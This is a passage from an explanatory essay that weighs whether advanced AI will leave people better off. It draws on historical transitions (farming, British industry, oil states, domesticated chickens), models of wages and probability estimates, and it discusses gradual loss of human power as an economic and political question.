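| More capital and some AI | 400 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 0.50 |
| More capital and much more AI | 400 | 100 | 1,500 | 800 | 0.25 |

Without AI, quadrupling the capital doubles everyone's pay. With 1,500 AI workers, output is eight times its starting level, but pay has halved and humans earn only 3 per cent of the total. If capital grew as fast as the combined workforce, pay would stay at 0.50. People who own shares in the AI, or receive some of its profits from the state, could still be much richer.

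The result depends on AI being able to do every job in the model. If there is still work that only people can do, they could earn a great deal for it. According to Drago and Laine, the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh have simulated both possibilities. Wages collapsed when machines could eventually do everything, but fell sharply and later recovered when automation stalled with some tasks left over.

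### Is being needed enough, or even necessary?

Farming counts against any claim that useful workers are sure to prosper. Landlords and rulers needed farmers for thousands of years, yet most farmers stayed poor. Usefulness didn't bring prosperity to the slaves who dug Mesopotamia's canals either. Industrial workers had other advantages, such as unions and eventually votes. But the history of farming doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, because people's labour could be necessary for shared gains without being enough to secure them.

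The oil states are a better test of whether it is necessary. Drago and Laine compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and they had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. By 2010 deaths among young children had fallen from 159 per 1,000 births to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Research that Drago and Laine cite suggests that rulers such as Oman's spent oil money on the public because they feared revolt. Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, did better still, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen.

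Drago and Laine accept these exceptions but doubt that they would carry over to AI. Few countries are governed as well as Norway, and a state with AI surveillance and armed drones may have little to fear from a revolt. Rulers of oil states also have a reason to develop other industries because oil runs out, and that reason would not apply to AI.

The comparison with oil states is less gloomy than its proponents suggest. Countries whose income didn't depend on workers have fared very differently, in large part because of the institutions they already had. Today's rich democracies have institutions more like Norway's than Equatorial Guinea's. But oil supplies only about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue, and Norway still needs teachers, nurses and taxpayers. No country has yet had to look after a population whose work it hardly needed.

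*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual accounts, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. People might interrupt it. Office workers who lose their jobs can vote, unlike nearly all the handloom weavers whose petitions Parliament rejected. However, Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. The outcome probably depends on how early people notice that they are losing power.

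### What happened to the chickens

Kulveit and colleagues compare people in an economy run by AI to cattle on an industrial farm, which neither understand nor influence the systems they depend on. Landymore (2026) reports in *Harvard Professor Warns That AI Execs Are Pushing World Toward Factory Farming* that the Harvard historian Jill Lepore has used a similar image. *The Darwinian Honeymoon* (2026), an essay about chickens, develops the comparison into an argument about how much past progress proves.

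The essay says there were perhaps tens of millions of red junglefowl, the chicken's wild ancestor, when people began to domesticate them about 7,000 years ago. By 1700 there were perhaps a billion chickens. They ranged freely by day, slept in coops, ate food that people gave them and mostly died quickly. Farmers could not easily crowd them indoors, because the birds would have fallen ill. Then antibiotics and vaccines made crowding possible, and vitamin D in the feed replaced sunlight. Companies could now raise birds in huge sheds and breed them to grow so fast that some can't walk. The way chickens lived up to 1700 was therefore a poor guide to how people would treat them later.

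Claude, a language model, supplied the essay's facts and a second copy of Claude checked them, but some need correcting. Chickens were probably domesticated much later than 7,000 years ago, since the oldest definite chicken bones, identified in 2022 by a team led by the archaeologist Joris Peters, are about 3,500 years old and come from central Thailand. The figure of a billion chickens in 1700 is a guess, because nobody counted them. The increase was a hundredfold, as the essay says, only if there were ten million wild birds to begin with; if there were fifty million, it was twentyfold. The essay also describes laying hens as spending their whole lives in battery cages, but the European Union banned the traditional kind in 2012. The main claim still holds, because factory farming did make most chickens' lives much worse.

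It is less clear that the earlier period was good. One reader objected that population size doesn't measure well-being, and asked how poor people would have to be before they agreed to live as the property of a superior species, fed and protected until their owners killed them. Harari makes the same point about Jericho, where the population grew tenfold but people's lives got worse. If free-ranging chickens were also badly off, their history contains no good period for people to compare with their own.

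*Clarifying the Darwinian Honeymoon*, a follow-up by the same author, denies that humans will share the chickens' fate, since humans are much more powerful. Its point is narrower. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that people's gains will last and that they will last only while people are useful. Both ideas lead us to expect that life would improve between 1800 and today. If each makes that improvement 90 per cent likely, then after seeing it the probability that the gains will last is

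(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5

which is what it was before. Two centuries of progress are strong evidence against the idea that technology always makes life worse, but they can't tell us whether the progress depends on people being useful.

This reasoning is sound, so the relevant evidence must come from people who are no longer useful to those in power. Rich countries spend heavily on pensions and care for people who will never work again, whereas chickens past laying age get no such support. That favours the more hopeful view, although pensioners also vote, own property and have children who work.

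### Would a slow change be safer?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology" and expect its effects to unfold over decades, as those of electricity and industry did. Firms have to reorganise their work before a new technology is much use to them, and regulation and habit slow them further. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, workers would have time to retrain, and new jobs, including supervising AI, would have time to appear. AT&T's slow automation of its switchboards is an example of this delay. The bison nations also seem to have suffered less where the herds disappeared slowly.

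Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI, even as a normal technology, could bring large job losses in particular occupations, greater inequality, mass surveillance and concentrated power. Slow change gives people time to respond to such problems, but it doesn't ensure that they will. The weavers' incomes, for example, fell for decades.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about speed. It expects AI to start improving itself in a repeating cycle within two to ten years, and soon to be able to do things they rule out. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another critique, grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It disagrees with them on the larger question of whether AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

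These views are partly compatible. AI could improve very quickly in laboratories while hospitals, courts and small firms took years to adopt it. But this delay protects existing workers only as long as their employers survive. A new company that relies on AI from the start has no old habits to change, and could take customers from established companies that are slower to adopt it.

Whether a change is slow also depends on how fast a society can respond. Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, argue that new technologies are dangerous at first because destructive uses are easier to find than constructive ones. Nuclear bombs, for example, came a decade before nuclear power for homes. Laws, treaties and customs then bring the technology under control, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Gabe and Shimi think societies are losing this ability, because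 technology now changes faster and institutions have weakened. If so, the recoveries on Makrehchi's list are a poor guide to future ones.

Gabe and Shimi's evidence for a decline is weaker than their account of the past. They cite social media and junk food as shocks that society has failed to absorb, but both are recent, and by Makrehchi's account societies needed decades to govern printing. Gabe and Shimi also say that human extinction is the default result if AI development continues as it has. That claim needs a separate argument about what AI systems would do, because institutions can be slow and weak without everyone dying.

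### What two cases can tell us

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of success on the next try after s successes in n tries:

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

If farming and industry both count as successes because later generations gained, Laplace's rule of succession gives AI a 3 in 4 chance of succeeding too. The rule starts by treating every possible success rate p, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. It then weights each rate by p², the probability of two successes in two trials at that rate. The weighted average is ¼ ÷ ⅓, or ¾.

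The answer changes with what one counts:

| Cases counted | Successes | Cases | Estimate for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming and industry | 2 | 2 | 75 per cent |
| Eleven separate origins of farming, and industry | 12 | 12 | 93 per cent |
| Farming and industry as one long transition | 1 | 1 | 67 per cent |
| Farming, industry and the loss of the bison | 2 | 3 | 60 per cent |
| Farming alone, as judged in 1700 | 0 | 1 | 33 per cent |

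The 93 per cent figure is the least defensible. Farming's large gains arrived only with industry, so counting eleven origins of farming counts the same gain repeatedly. This is also a reason to treat farming and industry as one case. If the question is whether the people who went through a change, or their descendants, eventually ended up better off, the loss of the bison belongs on the list, because the nations that depended on the herds are still poorer than others.

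The last row shows how much the estimate depends on when it is made. In 1700 most farmers were still poor and lost about as many children as foragers did. Someone who counted farming as a failure for those reasons would have given industry a one in three chance of making life better. Industry did make life better, and a later generation may find that our judgement was premature too.

The estimate also depends on the starting assumption, because two cases are too few to outweigh it. Someone who began by doubting that transitions end well, as though they had already seen two failures, would put the chance of a good outcome at (2 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 50 per cent.

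Laplace's rule also gives a 75 per cent chance that AI will hurt many people at first, since farming and industry both did. Manheim's 67 per cent is close to this. If there is a 75 per cent chance that things end well, and two in three good outcomes follow a bad period, then the chance of a good outcome is 50 per cent after a bad period and 25 per cent without one, which leaves a 25 per cent chance that things don't end well. These figures show how early harm and a good outcome can both be likely, but they are too uncertain to plan by.

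All these estimates depend on AI being the same kind of change as farming and industry. Manheim notes that it could instead be the same kind of change as the appearance of a new and smarter species. The nearest precedent would then be our own arrival, which went badly for many other animals. He adds that the cases are so few and so different that a person's views about what has changed could easily outweigh the historical average.

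Failures may also leave no one to observe them. Suppose 100 worlds each go through two transitions, and any failure kills everyone in that world. If each transition has a 50 per cent chance of success, people survive in about 25 worlds. If the chance is 90 per cent, they survive in about 81. Survivors see two successes in either case, so they can't infer the odds from that record alone. Some philosophers reply that being alive is itself evidence for the higher chance, because more people survive under it.

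This problem matters little for farming or early industry. A failed transition to farming would have caused hunger but left survivors. The problem matters more for nuclear weapons and the most dangerous forms of AI, because the historical record could not include a failure that killed everyone.

Predictions of how long the bad period will last have even less support. Manheim puts farming's harmful period at about 10,000 years and industry's at about 100, and wonders whether AI's might be a single terrible year. One year follows if each period is a hundredth as long as the one before, but other curves also fit both points. If the length is 10,000 years divided by a fixed power of the transition's place in the sequence (1 for farming, 2 for industry, 3 for AI), the third period lasts about seven years. If 1 divided by the length rises by equal steps, from 0.0001 to 0.01 to 0.0199, the third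 period lasts about 50 years. A straight line also fits both points, but it gives the third period an impossible length of minus 9,800 years.

The two lengths are also doubtful, because height, wages and child survival recovered at different times. Manheim also points out that the depth of the trough matters a great deal. A year that included an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war could do more harm than several decades of low wages.

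### How alike are the three transitions?

| | Farming | Industry in Britain | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Thousands of years; about 1 km a year across Europe | About a century; one trade could collapse within decades | Forecasts range from a few years to several decades |
| Who decided, or decides | Nobody overall; many families and villages | Mill owners, under a Parliament that few men could elect | A few companies and governments, and the firms that adopt it |
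| Is human labour still necessary? | Yes, probably more than before | Yes, though not in every trade | Perhaps not for most paid work |
| Can people reverse it? | At first; later only with far fewer people | Not in practice | Disputed; probably easier early on |
| Did people foresee the harm? | Almost certainly not | In part | Yes, widely |

AI resembles industry more than farming in most of these respects. The most important difference from both is that AI may make people's labour unnecessary, which would affect how workers could claim a share of the gains.

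Britain's Luddites were concerned about who controlled the machines. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) takes up that concern and argues that corporations should not decide alone how society uses AI. A few companies control the most capable AI, but voters today have powers that the Luddites lacked. The shift to farming had no such owners to petition or regulate, so nobody could have steered it.

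Optimists and pessimists both tend to assume that nobody can reverse such a change. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* draws this lesson from printing. Venice's ruler, the Doge, ignored a critic named de Strata who complained that printers were flooding the market with indecent books. This is one failed campaign, and Venice had no power over presses elsewhere in Europe. The most capable AI needs enormous amounts of capital and electricity, which gives a few governments a better chance of slowing it. Their chance shrinks once developers publish a model, because AI models then spread cheaply, as Makrehchi notes. It may shrink again as businesses come to depend on AI, much as farming villages grew too large to go back to foraging.

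The best reason to hope that AI's bad period will be milder is that people can foresee the harm. No early farmer could have known that her descendants would have worse teeth. Britain had some warning, and one of Manheim's readers doubts that London had to wait so long for better sewers, since Rome had built aqueducts some 1,500 years earlier. But foresight helps only if somebody acts on it, and Parliament did nothing for the weavers even when it knew of their losses.
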